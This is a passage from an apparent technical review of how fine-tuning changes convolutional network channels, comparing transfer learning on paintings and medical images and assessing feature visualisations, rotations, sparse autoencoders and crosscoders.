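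In a follow-up, *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) looked for channels that respond to such patches, examining the same architectures at three depths with five of the datasets. They described each patch by measurements of properties such as edges and texture. For up to 50 channels per layer, a program searched for a combination of measurements that separated patches with strong activations from those with weak ones.

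The researchers tested each description on patches that the search had not used. They accepted it if matching patches activated the channel significantly more than non-matching ones, with at least a medium difference. A medium difference means roughly that a random matching patch activates the channel more strongly than a random non-matching one about two-thirds of the time. Of 48,013 combinations of channel and measurement type, 13,164 (27%) met both conditions. If no description had been informative, about 2,400 would have passed the significance test by chance, and fewer would have met both conditions.

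The share of accepted descriptions fell from 40% in the middle layers the researchers examined to 27% in somewhat deeper ones and 12% in the deepest. These figures exaggerate the decline because the researchers tested the two most successful types of description, edge measurements and Gabor filters, only in the middle layers. But a set of texture measurements tested at all three depths also became less successful, falling from 55% to 47% and then 34%, so part of the decline seems real.

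This does not show that the networks relied on the channels to classify the background. Sugarcane had the highest share of accepted descriptions (41%) but only moderate background bias, while Cassava had the lowest share (19%) but strong bias. Dalal and colleagues did not alter any channels to see whether the predictions changed. Enlarging a patch from 20 to 224 pixels also blurs it, so the channels received images unlike those used in training.

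Neither of the agricultural studies compares channels before and after fine-tuning. Channels in the middle layers of an ImageNet-pretrained network already respond to edges and textures, and many might respond the same way to patches of soil or leaves. Running the same patches through the pretrained networks would show whether fine-tuning made these channels sensitive to the background or they already were.

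## Does a network trained on the domain from scratch learn the same features?

A channel's pattern in a fine-tuned network may come from ImageNet, the target images or both. Training a network from scratch on the target images helps to separate the two sources. A network trained from scratch on paintings learned early filters similar to those learned from ImageNet, but its later channels were hard to interpret. Training from scratch on some medical images did not produce even the usual edge filters.

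### Paintings without ImageNet

Gonthier and colleagues trained InceptionV1 from random weights on the styles of RASTA. The optimised images for its early channels looked like those of an ImageNet network. The images for middle and late channels were much harder to interpret, although some of these channels had clearly specialised. One responded mainly to ukiyo-e prints and another to Magic Realist paintings. The researchers suggest that a network with so much capacity may not need very specific filters.

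Gonthier and colleagues trained a network with frozen early layers from ImageNet and found that its middle layers learned recognisable patterns without pretraining, including drapery and checkerboards. They were surprised that such structured detectors emerged from a fairly small dataset.

| Network | Starting weights | Accuracy on RASTA | Mean distance from starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | ImageNet, all frozen | 30.95% | 0 |
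| From scratch | Random | 45.29% | 8.13 |
| Half from scratch | Early layers from ImageNet and frozen, the rest random | 50.35% | 6.52 |
| Fine-tuned | ImageNet | 55.18% | 1.26 |

The training settings differed in more than the from-scratch network's longer training and random cropping. The half-from-scratch network also trained for up to 200 passes, but it used the Adam optimiser and slightly shifted or mirrored images, while the from-scratch network used a falling learning rate and deep supervision. The frozen early layers may therefore not be the only cause of the five-point gap between the two networks. The difference in legibility may also have other causes, since deep supervision strongly affected channel 52 in the fine-tuning runs.

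Comparing the weight distances requires similar care. The from-scratch network's weights moved more than six times as far as the fine-tuned network's, but it also trained for up to ten times as many passes. Its weights had to change more because random weights contain no useful filters.

### First-layer filters from eye scans, X-rays and faces

Yosinski and colleagues (2014) wrote that networks trained on images all tend to learn first-layer filters that resemble Gabor filters or blobs of colour. The paintings fit this rule, but *Transfusion* (Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) found exceptions in medical imaging.

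"Transfusion: Understanding Transfer Learning for Medical Imaging" used about 250,000 photographs of the retina, which doctors examine for damage caused by diabetes, and 223,000 chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection. The networks were ResNet-50, Inception-v3 and a family of small networks with four or five convolutional layers. Each was trained three times from random weights and three times from ImageNet weights.

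The first-layer filters of ResNet-50 looked much the same after training on retinal images. Random filters stayed mostly random, and the Gabor filters from ImageNet remained. The filters changed much more in CBR-Small, which has less than a tenth as many weights. It did not appear to learn any Gabor filters when it started from random weights, and training erased some of the ones it had when it started from ImageNet weights.

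The analysis by Chowers and Weiss suggests a possible reason. In their formula, the strength of each wave in small image patches, the learning rate and the number of training steps determine the mix of frequencies in the first layer. Raghu and colleagues used retina images 587 pixels wide, so a 7 × 7 patch usually covers a smooth area with little contrast. Fine waves would then take much longer to appear in the filters than in training on ImageNet. Comparing the energy profile of the retina filters with the one the formula predicts would test this explanation.

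Training on a small dataset can also leave first-layer filters poorly developed. Srivastava and Grill-Spector (2018), in *The Effect of Learning Strategy versus Inherent Architecture Properties*, trained AlexNet to recognise 101 people from greyscale photographs on a plain background. The training set held 12 views of each person, or 1,212 images. When training started from random weights, the first-layer filters stayed noisy, and only some showed a faint orientation. Filters pretrained on ImageNet kept their clear edges through fine-tuning and looked almost the same as frozen ones.

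Srivastava and Grill-Spector think that edge detectors develop only when a network sees objects in many positions and sizes. The face network may also have trained too little to develop them. In *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (Agrawal, Girshick and Malik, 2014), the first layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet closely resembled its final state after 15,000 steps, or about 3.8 million images. The face network would have needed about 3,000 passes through its training set to process as many images. The comparison is rough because the face network used much smaller batches and so made more updates per image. The networks that Chowers and Weiss trained from scratch on CelebA's face images did develop the usual profile, so training on faces does not itself prevent it.

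Filters from medical networks seem less unusual when all layers are considered together. *An Empirical Investigation of Model-to-Model Distribution Shifts in Trained Convolutional Filters* (2022) found that the mix of filter shapes varied little between most kinds of image, but that medical networks contained many structurally similar filters. Gavrikov and Keuper (2022), in *Does Medical Imaging learn different Convolution Filters?*, traced this similarity to particular architectures and found that medical networks with standard architectures had much the same mix as other networks. However, two networks with the same mix of filter shapes can still combine their filters into different detectors.

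### How far the starting weights influence each layer

Raghu and colleagues measured the influence of the starting weights with canonical correlation analysis (CCA). They trained pairs of ResNet-50 networks on medical images and compared the two networks of each pair layer by layer, where 1 means that the layers match perfectly:

| Starting weights | First layer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
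|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same ImageNet weights | 0.865 | 0.559 | 0.421 | 0.343 | 0.313 |
| Two sets of random weights | 0.647 | 0.369 | 0.277 | 0.256 | 0.276 |
| Difference | 0.218 | 0.191 | 0.144 | 0.086 | 0.037 |

By the last block, networks with the same ImageNet start were hardly more alike than networks with different random starts. Raghu and colleagues concluded that pretraining mainly affects the lowest layers. However, only the ImageNet pairs shared their starting weights, so part of the difference between the two kinds of pair may come from the shared start rather than from what the networks learned on ImageNet. Testing pairs that start from the same random weights would separate these two effects.

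Shared starting weights probably matter, because the lowest layers of ResNet-50 changed little during training even when they started from random weights. In the first layer, the similarity between two networks before training predicted their similarity afterwards, with an *R*² of 0.75 when one network started from ImageNet weights and the other from random ones, and 0.84 when both started from random weights. The small network showed no such pattern.

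 Raghu and colleagues take this as a sign that ResNet-50 is much larger than the task requires.

Pretraining also helped the large network, ResNet-50, more than the smaller ones. A network's AUC is the chance that it ranks a random diseased image above a random healthy one. With all the retina images, ImageNet weights raised the AUC of ResNet-50 from 96.4% to 96.7%, and that of CBR-Small from 95.7% to 95.8%. With only 5,000 images, they raised the AUC of ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%, but that of CBR-LargeT, a small network, only from 93.6% to 93.9%. Without pretraining, CBR-LargeT therefore did better than ResNet-50 on the small dataset.

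### Features or well-scaled weights?

These results started a dispute about what pretraining supplies. The usual view was that it supplies features, such as edge and texture detectors, which the new task can use. Raghu and colleagues argued that much of the benefit comes from weights of a suitable size. To test this, they discarded the features and kept only the statistics of each layer *l*:

$$w\sim\mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu_l,\tilde\sigma_l^2)$$

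They drew every weight independently from a normal distribution with the mean *μ̃*<sub>l</sub> and variance *σ̃*<sub>l</sub>² of that layer's ImageNet weights. This turns a Gabor filter into random noise of about the same strength. ResNet-50 still learned much faster from these weights than from ordinary random ones. With 10,000 retina images, its AUC was 93.3% from ordinary random weights, 94.4% from weights with the copied means and variances, and 94.8% from the ImageNet weights, so the means and variances alone gave about three-quarters of the gain.

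The scale of the initial weights may matter because it affects how quickly training can change a filter. Batch normalisation cancels the overall size of a filter's weights, so doubling them hardly affects the network's output. But Adam's first step moves every weight by about the learning rate, which was 0.001 for the retina images. That step is a tenth of the weights' typical size if their standard deviation is 0.01, but a fortieth if it is 0.04. Copying the variances could therefore work like choosing a better learning rate for each layer.

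Raghu and colleagues did find a role for features in the lowest layers. When they copied ImageNet weights into part of ResNet-50, the first layer gave the largest single gain in training speed. Gabor filters generated from a formula worked equally well there, so the network benefited from edge detectors whether or not they were learned from photographs. They also tested a network that kept the ImageNet weights up to the second block, with half as many channels and random initial weights in the later blocks. It trained as fast and performed as well as a network with full transfer.

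*Pre-Warm* (2026) fills half of a small network's first layer with ready-made filters, using patterns extracted from patches in the first batch of training images. This can work better than random weights, but the most useful set of patterns differs between datasets.

### Shuffling the images

In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) separated the benefit of pretrained features from other benefits of pretraining by destroying the patterns that features detect. They trained ResNet-50 on four sets of 50,000 images. One set contained chest X-rays, and the others contained photographs, clip art and quick line drawings of the same 345 kinds of object. Starting from ImageNet weights improved the results on all four sets, most of all on the photographs.

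They then cut the images of objects into square blocks and shuffled the blocks. An image 224 pixels wide contains 784 blocks of 8 × 8 pixels. After shuffling, a block may still show an edge or some texture, but an eye or a wheel is broken up. With blocks of a single pixel, only the set of colours remains. In the most extreme version, they shuffled the red, green and blue values separately, so even the colours were lost.

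For photographs and clip art, the relative advantage of ImageNet weights shrank with block size, as one would expect if features mattered. For line drawings, it did not shrink this way. On all three collections, networks with ImageNet weights kept learning quickly as the blocks got smaller, while those with random weights slowed drastically. Neyshabur and colleagues concluded that features are very important but that low-level statistics also help, especially with learning speed.

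The advantage is measured as a percentage of the pretrained network's accuracy, so it can stay the same while the gap in accuracy shrinks. Suppose accuracy falls from 60% to 6% with ImageNet weights and from 45% to 4.5% with random ones. The relative advantage is 25% in both cases, though the gap has fallen from 15 points to 1.5. The result for speed is harder to dismiss, but it shows only that something other than spatial features helps. Well-scaled weights may be one reason, but Neyshabur and colleagues did not include networks with copied statistics.

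They also started fine-tuning from checkpoints saved at different points in ImageNet training. On line drawings, final accuracy stopped improving after about the tenth checkpoint. On photographs and clip art, it kept improving until about the sixtieth, although the gain in fine-tuning speed had levelled off by the tenth. The later part of pretraining thus seems to add features that suit photographs and clip art but do little for line drawings.

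### Where the trained networks end up

Neyshabur and colleagues also compared the weights of the trained networks. The table gives distances over the whole network:

| Pair of networks | Clip art | Chest X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned networks | 178 | 200 |
| Two networks trained from scratch | 822 | 255 |
| Fine-tuned network and its ImageNet start | 157 | 237 |
| From-scratch network and the ImageNet network | 812 | 598 |

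On clip art, the from-scratch networks ended far from each other and from the ImageNet network. On X-rays, two from-scratch networks were only slightly further apart than two fine-tuned ones. In a separate measurement on the three object collections, from-scratch networks moved three to four times as far from their starting weights as fine-tuned networks did. On X-rays, they moved slightly less far than fine-tuned networks. The X-ray result agrees with the finding that ResNet-50 changes little on medical images, although the X-ray runs also used larger batches and a constant learning rate.

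Distance alone doesn't show whether two networks have found related solutions. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore blended the weights *θ*<sub>A</sub> and *θ*<sub>B</sub> of two trained networks and tested the result:

$$\theta_\lambda=(1-\lambda)\,\theta_A+\lambda\,\theta_B$$

As λ goes from 0 to 1, the blend changes from network A to network B. Between two fine-tuned networks, accuracy stayed high throughout, and some blends were slightly better than either network. The researchers describe such networks as lying in the same basin, a region of weights with uniformly low error. Between two networks trained from scratch, accuracy dropped in the middle.

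Some drop is expected when the two networks have their channels in a different order. If channel 1 detects wheels in one network and leaves in the other, the filter halfway between them may detect neither. But the drop was only slightly smaller when both networks started from the same random weights, so comparing channels by number is risky even between from-scratch networks with a common start. Starting from ImageNet weights keeps fine-tuned networks much closer together, although individual channels can still diverge, as channel 52 did on paintings.

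The similarity of the layers is less clear. Neyshabur and colleagues report a CKA below 0.01 in most layers between from-scratch and fine-tuned networks, and similar values between pairs of from-scratch networks. Gonthier and colleagues got far higher scores when they compared their from-scratch painting network with its random initialisation, and concluded that paintings are closer to natural images than X-rays are. But Neyshabur and colleagues found equally low values on clip art, so the use of X-rays can't fully explain their low scores. The two teams also compared different pairs of networks, and Neyshabur and colleagues used a ResNet-50 without batch normalisation.

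Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues found nearly the opposite with CKA in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images* (2022). Their convolutional networks learned similar features whether they started from ImageNet weights or from copied statistics, except in the final layers. This fits Kornblith and colleagues' earlier results on small photographs better than the near-zero scores do.

### Replies from more medical datasets

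Matsoukas and colleagues repeated the test with copied statistics on five medical datasets. They trained each network five times, and the averages for ResNet-50 were:

| Dataset | Images | Measure | Random weights | Copied statistics | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 3,662 | Agreement with the correct grade (kappa) | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | AUC | 0.919 | 0.933 | 0.957 |
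| Skin lesions | 25,331 | Recall | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | AUC | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | AUC | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

On the three smaller datasets, copied statistics accounted for little or none of the gain, so the features themselves must have helped. On the two largest, ImageNet weights were hardly better than copied statistics. Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies had found an isolated case, a large dataset that looks very different from ImageNet. In a vision transformer, which has fewer built-in assumptions about image structure, the features helped on all five datasets.

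We can't separate the effects of size and dissimilarity in their datasets, because the two largest are also the least like ImageNet by the researchers' measure. The retina experiments in *Transfusion* isolate size better, since they use different amounts of the same data. There the advantage of ImageNet weights for ResNet-50 fell from 2.4 points with 5,000 images to 0.1 with 100,000.

On 10,000 retina images, Raghu and colleagues got most of the gain by copying only the statistics of the pretrained weights, whereas Matsoukas and colleagues got almost none of it this way on a smaller retina dataset. The learning rates may explain the difference. Raghu and colleagues used fixed settings, but Matsoukas and colleagues searched for a suitable rate and gave the randomly initialised networks one three times as high. If copying the statistics helps partly by correcting the learning rate, a well-chosen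 rate would remove much of the advantage.

The studies' findings also differ on which layers supply useful features. Matsoukas and colleagues copied ImageNet weights up to a chosen layer and copied only the statistics of the weights in the layers above. On small datasets, each additional layer of ImageNet weights helped a convolutional network a little. Raghu and colleagues found useful features mainly in the lowest layers, but they measured this on a large dataset and partly by training speed.

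Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *USB Gym* (2026) compares three ultrasound networks with counterparts trained from scratch and finds differences in final error of 1.88, 0.58 and 0.04 millimetres. The intervals for all three differences include zero, but the test was too small to show that the networks perform equally well. *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026) finds that ImageNet pretraining works better for wildlife photographs than pretraining on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection closer to the test images. Both kinds of pretraining provide weights with a learned scale, so the difference in performance probably comes from the features.

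Two further papers use CKA to look for reuse. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) takes networks pretrained on unlabelled images and compares them before and after fine-tuning on CT scans. The low and middle layers stayed similar, while the highest changed most. *Learning Features, Not Layouts* (2026) compares pretrained and from-scratch attention-based networks on breast ultrasound. Designs whose pretrained and from-scratch versions had more similar middle layers gained more from pretraining. The paper presents this as supporting evidence of reuse, not proof. The caution is justified because a from-scratch network has no ImageNet features to reuse, so both networks could also have learned the same things from the ultrasound images.

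### Hard to read is not the same as less useful

For recognising painting styles, the from-scratch network was more accurate than the frozen ImageNet network, 45% against 31%, although its middle and late channels were much harder to interpret. Agrawal and colleagues had also found that a from-scratch network overtook frozen ImageNet features in object detection when it had more labelled data. With 13,000 labelled objects, a from-scratch AlexNet scored 40.7%, against 45.5% for the frozen features. With 37,000, the from-scratch network reached 52.3%. Fine-tuning beat both approaches at each size, scoring 54.1% and 59.2%.

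The from-scratch painting network did much worse as a starting point for other tasks. Gonthier and colleagues fine-tuned their RASTA networks on the two small art collections:

| Starting network | Paintings | IconArt |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 64.8% | 59.2% |
| RASTA, half from scratch | 59.6% | 59.4% |
| RASTA, from scratch | 49.1% | 50.1% |

On both collections, even frozen ImageNet features scored higher than the from-scratch network. The from-scratch features were therefore less useful for these tasks as well as harder to interpret, but one didn't necessarily cause the other. Gonthier and colleagues blame the limited size of RASTA, which could have caused both.

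A channel can be useful without a clear meaning of its own. Agrawal and colleagues looked for channels in AlexNet's fifth layer that respond to every image of one class and to nothing else. They found a few, but most classes required several channels. If a from-scratch network spreads its features over more channels, pictures of single channels will look confusing even when the layer as a whole separates the classes well. Training a classifier on each layer would measure how much information the layer contains, regardless of how that information is spread across channels.

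Gonthier and colleagues averaged the predictions of the fine-tuned, half-from-scratch and from-scratch networks and reached 58.8% accuracy, compared with 55.2% for the fine-tuned network alone. The other two networks, whose features are less legible, may have learned something about style that the fine-tuned one missed. But averaging several networks often reduces random errors, so an average of three fine-tuned networks would be a better comparison than a single one.

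The test can also affect which features are more useful. In the face experiment, most networks, including those trained from scratch, recognised over 90% of the validation images. The fine-tuned networks did best when Srivastava and Grill-Spector moved the faces to new positions, but the networks trained from scratch did best on lower-resolution images.

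## How far can these pictures and single-channel comparisons be trusted?

A claim such as "fine-tuning turned a flower detector into a pediment detector" usually rests on two pictures and someone's description of them. The pictures can mislead if the author chose them for their clarity, or if the channel also responds to things that neither picture shows. Another run of the optimiser might have produced a different picture, and viewers sometimes see a pediment in an ambiguous pattern.

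### Controls for a before-and-after pair

Authors tend to print the pairs that show a clear change, so readers can't tell how common such changes are. A random sample of channels would let them estimate this. If 10 of 50 randomly chosen channels have clearly changed, the share in the whole layer is probably between 11% and 33%. The unselected sample that Szabó and colleagues published is nearly as good as a random one, because the order of channels is arbitrary. But it has only four channels per layer, which is too few to estimate the share for any one layer.

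A single picture also leaves out the other things a channel responds to. Suppose a channel responds to flowers with an activation of 10.0 and to pediments with 9.9, and fine-tuning reverses the two numbers. The image that activates the channel most switches from a flower to a pediment, although each response changed by only about 1%.

Cadena and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem with a simulated complex cell, a type of neuron in the visual cortex that responds to stripes of one width and direction wherever they fall. The simulated cell's response stayed above 80% of its maximum at every stripe position. Activation maximisation still produced stripes at the position with the slightly stronger response, so the cell appeared to respond only there. Starting again from different noise helped little, since four of six runs ended at the same image. When they searched for a diverse batch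 of images instead, the batch covered all the positions evenly. Making several pictures this way at each stage would have shown both flowers and pediments before and after fine-tuning.

The third control is a noise floor, meaning the difference between pictures made from the same weights. Using the same five random seeds at both stages gives 20 pairs of pictures from the same stage and 20 pairs that differ in both stage and seed. If the pairs from different stages differ no more than the pairs from the same stage, the pictures are no evidence of change. A third network's activations are a better measure of these differences than pixels, because two pictures of the same pattern rarely line up. Fine-tuning needs its own noise floor, since two runs with the same settings can turn the same channel into different detectors.

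Szabó and colleagues repeated the search for their generated faces and got similar but not identical images. They point out that every search started from the same average face and only the generator's noise input was random, so the results could vary more than these repeats show.

Blind rating reduces the risk that viewers see a change because they expect one. When Zhou and colleagues had paid raters check their automatic labels, they randomly mixed in descriptions written by people without revealing which was which. For a before-and-after comparison, raters could see three pictures of one channel, two from one stage with different seeds and one from the other stage, and pick the odd one out. If they do no better than the 33% expected from guessing, there is no visible change to describe.

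### Do optimised images help people predict a channel's responses?

If a picture shows what a channel detects, someone who has seen it should be able to predict how the channel responds to a new image. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this with channels from many layers of an InceptionV1 trained on ImageNet. Participants saw two photographs and had to pick the one that activated a channel very strongly, while the other activated it very weakly. As a guide, they had nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, which were either real photographs or optimised with the 2017 recipe.

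The ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised images and 92% with photographs. Without references, their accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were also more confident with photographs than with optimised images, and their correct answers were 3.7 seconds faster on average.

In a second experiment, 23 people using the same layout answered correctly 72% of the time with optimised images and 91% with photographs. When the only reference was a single strongly activating image, accuracy fell to about 65% for an optimised image and 73% for a photograph. If participants guessed whenever they didn't know the answer, 65% correct means they knew it in only about 30% of trials. Many before-and-after comparisons also show just one optimised image per stage.

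Borowski and colleagues also made the task easy on purpose. They took the two test photographs from opposite extremes of the channel's responses to measure the best possible performance, but most images a network processes produce responses somewhere in between. Testing on photographs could also have given photographs an unfair advantage as references. Borowski and colleagues reply that the pictures are meant to explain how a network handles natural images, which seems right. For a network fine-tuned on paintings, the equivalent test images would be paintings.

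Participants did only slightly better on channels chosen for their legible pictures than on random ones, and the difference was not significant. Selecting readable channels therefore doesn't seem to greatly exaggerate how informative the pictures are. The experiment didn't address the effect of selecting the channels that changed most. People familiar with convolutional networks did no better than lay people, so the controls are still needed when experts interpret the pictures.

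A better argument for optimised images than their legibility is that, unlike photographs, they should contain only what causes the activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They took a photograph that strongly activates a channel and made two copies, each with a plain square of 90 × 90 pixels covering about a sixth of the image. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more strongly.

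Fifty people recruited online took part in each of five conditions. They were right in 67% of trials when the references were optimised images, and in 66% to 67% when the references were photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. They were right in 60% of trials without references, the only condition that differed significantly from the others.

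Simple rules came close to these scores. Someone who knew nothing about the channel would have scored about 63% by always choosing the copy with the main object uncovered, or the one whose square hid less contrast. Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the participants' scores, since the two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher on the same task.

Performance was high for a few channels, near chance for many and clearly below chance for one. Participants tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. The squares had a fixed size and couldn't always cover exactly the part that mattered, so a finer test might favour optimised images more. On this evidence, optimised images help people a little, but no more than real images do.

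Neither experiment used a fine-tuned network. To test one, researchers could ask people to predict which of two paintings activates a fine-tuned channel more strongly, showing some of them the channel's picture from before fine-tuning and others its picture from after. If both groups did equally well, we could infer little from the visible difference between the pictures about how the channel responds to paintings.

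### Do networks process optimised images like photographs?

People might fail to use a picture even when it is accurate, so Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, measured the network's own response to the pictures. They optimised images for the class outputs of an ordinary InceptionV1 and fed them back into the network. If the picture for "cat" contains what makes photographs of cats activate the cat output, it should activate roughly the same units in the earlier layers as those photographs do.

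For each layer, they calculated the rank correlation between the activations that two images cause. They did this for two photographs of the same class, for two photographs of different classes, and for a photograph and an optimised image of the same class. Then they rescaled the third value:

$$\text{score}=\frac{\rho_{\text{optimised}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}{\rho_{\text{same}}-\rho_{\text{different}}}$$

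The score is 1 if the optimised image resembles photographs of its class as much as they resemble one another, and 0 if it resembles them no more than photographs of other classes do. For example, if the average correlation is 0.50 between photographs of the same class, 0.30 between photographs of different classes and 0.32 between the optimised image and photographs of its class, the score is 0.1.

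The scores were close to 0 throughout the first two-thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. In the earlier layers, a photograph of a cat had about as little in common with an optimised picture of a cat as with a photograph of a pizza. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that the optimised pictures don't explain how the network processes natural images.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment supports for hidden channels. Geirhos and colleagues accept that an optimised image may have different low-level features from a photograph, so low scores in the early layers are not very surprising. The low scores in the middle layers, which respond to object parts, are more troubling. But they tested only class outputs, because everyone knows what a cat output should detect. A channel in mixed4d has fewer layers beneath it, and its optimised image might pass the test more easily.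 One could check this by replacing the class photographs with the photographs that activate the channel most strongly.

Geirhos and colleagues also showed that someone with access to a network can alter it so that its optimised images mislead while its classifications barely change.

Geirhos and colleagues' theoretical argument also applies to ordinary networks. An optimised image shows what makes a channel respond most strongly, but gives little information about its response to other images. Suppose two channels both respond with 10 to the same optimised arch and with 0 to a blank image. One responds with 9 to a painted arch and 1 to painted drapery, while the other responds with 1 to the arch and 9 to the drapery. Their optimised images are identical, but they rank the two paintings in opposite orders. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, knowing which images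 produce the highest and lowest activations doesn't guarantee that we can predict the response to a new image better than by guessing the midpoint between those two values. It doesn't even guarantee that we can tell which of the two values the response will be closer to.

This worst-case result shows that the pictures are useless for at least one possible network, but it doesn't show that trained networks are like that, and Borowski's participants did predict responses better than chance. A guarantee is possible for functions whose value can change only slowly from one image to the next, but the user would have to know beforehand that the network has this property.

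Geirhos and colleagues recommend using optimised images to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always using them alongside real images. After fine-tuning, for example, an optimised image can suggest that a channel has come to detect drapery, but confirming this requires comparing the channel's responses to real paintings with and without drapery.

### Is a single channel the right thing to track?

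Even a perfect picture of a channel would describe only one direction in its layer. At each position, a layer of 256 channels produces 256 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with one axis per channel. A direction in this space can also combine channels, for example 0.7 times channel 12 plus 0.7 times channel 80. The next layer's filters compute weighted sums, so they can use such a combination as easily as a single channel.

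Earlier researchers had reported that random combinations of channels look as meaningful as single ones. If so, a channel would be an arbitrary thing to follow. Zhou and colleagues tested this on the 256 channels of the fifth layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes. They drew a random rotation *Q* and replaced the layer's output *f*(*x*) by

$$r=Q\,f(x),\qquad g(Q^{\top}r)=g(f(x))$$

where *g* stands for the rest of the network. The second equation holds because *Q*<sup>⊤</sup> undoes the rotation, so no information is lost.

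An example with two channels shows the effect on pictures. Suppose an arch gives activations of (10, 0) and a face gives (0, 10). Rotating the activations by 45 degrees changes them to (7.1, −7.1) and (7.1, 7.1). The first new channel responds equally to the arch and the face, but the next layer can still separate them by using the second channel.

The rotation removed 80% of the layer's distinct concept detectors, but retrained later layers were almost as accurate with the rotated features as with the original ones. Smaller rotations removed fewer detectors. The number of distinct detectors also fell when Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times each on networks trained on Places365 and ImageNet.

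The result supports following single channels, since in these networks they match human concepts much more often than random directions do. But it also shows that a layer can function without readable channels. If fine-tuning mixed the channels, many labels and pictures could change while the later layers still received the same information. Complete mixing is unlikely, because rectification acts on each channel separately and fine-tuning starts from the existing channels, but partial mixing would be easy to mistake for a loss of features.

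In the rotation experiment, the image patches that most strongly activated a random combination of channels looked highly consistent for some concepts, such as heads. But the combination overlapped less with labelled regions over the whole dataset than the best single channel did. A coherent set of top images is therefore weak evidence that a channel, or any other direction, reliably detects a concept.

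### Superposition: more features than channels

Mixing can also arise because a layer has more features to represent than it has channels. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network can then give each feature its own direction, even though the directions overlap. Take two channels and three features. An arch activates the channels at (10, 0), a face at (0, 10) and drapery at (7, 7). Filters in the next layer can recover the features from *a*<sub>1</sub> and *a*<sub>2</sub>, the activations of the two channels:

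| Image | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Arch: max(0, *a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>) | Face: max(0, *a*<sub>2</sub> − *a*<sub>1</sub>) | Drapery: max(0, *a*<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub> − 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Face | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Drapery | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Arch and face together | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first three rows are correct. In the last row, the network misses the arch and the face and detects drapery that isn't there. So the arrangement works only if the features rarely occur together.

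The strongest trigger of channel 1 is an arch, and that of channel 2 is a face. If fine-tuning on portraits strengthens the response to drapery from (7, 7) to (11, 11) and changes nothing else, drapery becomes the strongest trigger of both channels, although all three features keep their directions. Someone looking at the channels' pictures could wrongly infer that an arch detector and a face detector had both turned into drapery detectors, and that the network had lost two features and duplicated a third.

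### Sparse autoencoders in vision networks

Sparse autoencoders look for such directions by rewriting a layer's activations as a longer list of features. One did this for a mixed early channel of InceptionV1.

*Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* applies the method to a convolutional network trained on over 100,000 images of human neurons to classify cells as healthy or as having one of three Parkinson's mutations. Some of the network's channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, two structures inside cells. The autoencoder's features were more specific, and some picked out the envelope around the nucleus.

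The number and clarity of the features depend on two settings, the length of the list and the strength of the penalty on active features. The table gives three of the combinations tested, with the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the features:

| Features | Penalty | Active at once | Variation in activations lost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 original channels | – | – | – | 90.3% |
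| 4,096 | 200 | 13.2 | 24% | 89.5% |
| 4,096 | 3,200 | 2.9 | 72% | 88.2% |
| 8,192 | 800 | 9.8 | 30% | 89.9% |

The paper interprets the features obtained with a penalty of 3,200. Accuracy barely fell at that setting, but the features reproduced only 28% of the variation in the layer's activations, so they may leave out much of what the network represents. The study doesn't compare the network before and after fine-tuning. Training a separate autoencoder for each stage would also create a new matching problem, because feature 17 in one autoencoder need not correspond to feature 17 in the other.

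### Crosscoders: one list of features for two networks

A crosscoder avoids the matching problem by learning a single list for both networks. It receives the activations of both for the same input *x* and produces one set of feature strengths *f*<sub>j</sub>(*x*). From these it reconstructs each network's activations with separate directions:

$$\hat h^{\text{before}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{before}}+b^{\text{before}},\qquad \hat h^{\text{after}}(x)=\sum_j f_j(x)\,d_j^{\text{after}}+b^{\text{after}}$$

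Here *d*<sub>j</sub> is the direction of feature *j* in each network, and *b* is a constant. The lengths of the two directions indicate how much each network uses the feature:

$$\Delta_j=\frac12\left(1+\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{after}}\rVert-\lVert d_j^{\text{before}}\rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{after}}\rVert,\lVert d_j^{\text{before}}\rVert\big)}\right)$$

A value of 0 means that only the original network uses the feature, 0.5 that both use it equally, and 1 that only the fine-tuned network does. In the portrait example, a crosscoder that found the three true features would give arches and faces a value of 0.5. The length of the drapery direction grows from 9.9 to 15.6, so drapery would get 0.68, which correctly indicates an old feature that has become stronger.

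The recent tests of crosscoders described here all used language models. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the small language model Gemma 2 2B with the version its developers had fine-tuned for conversation. They found that the standard crosscoder often classifies a feature as new when the original model also has it.

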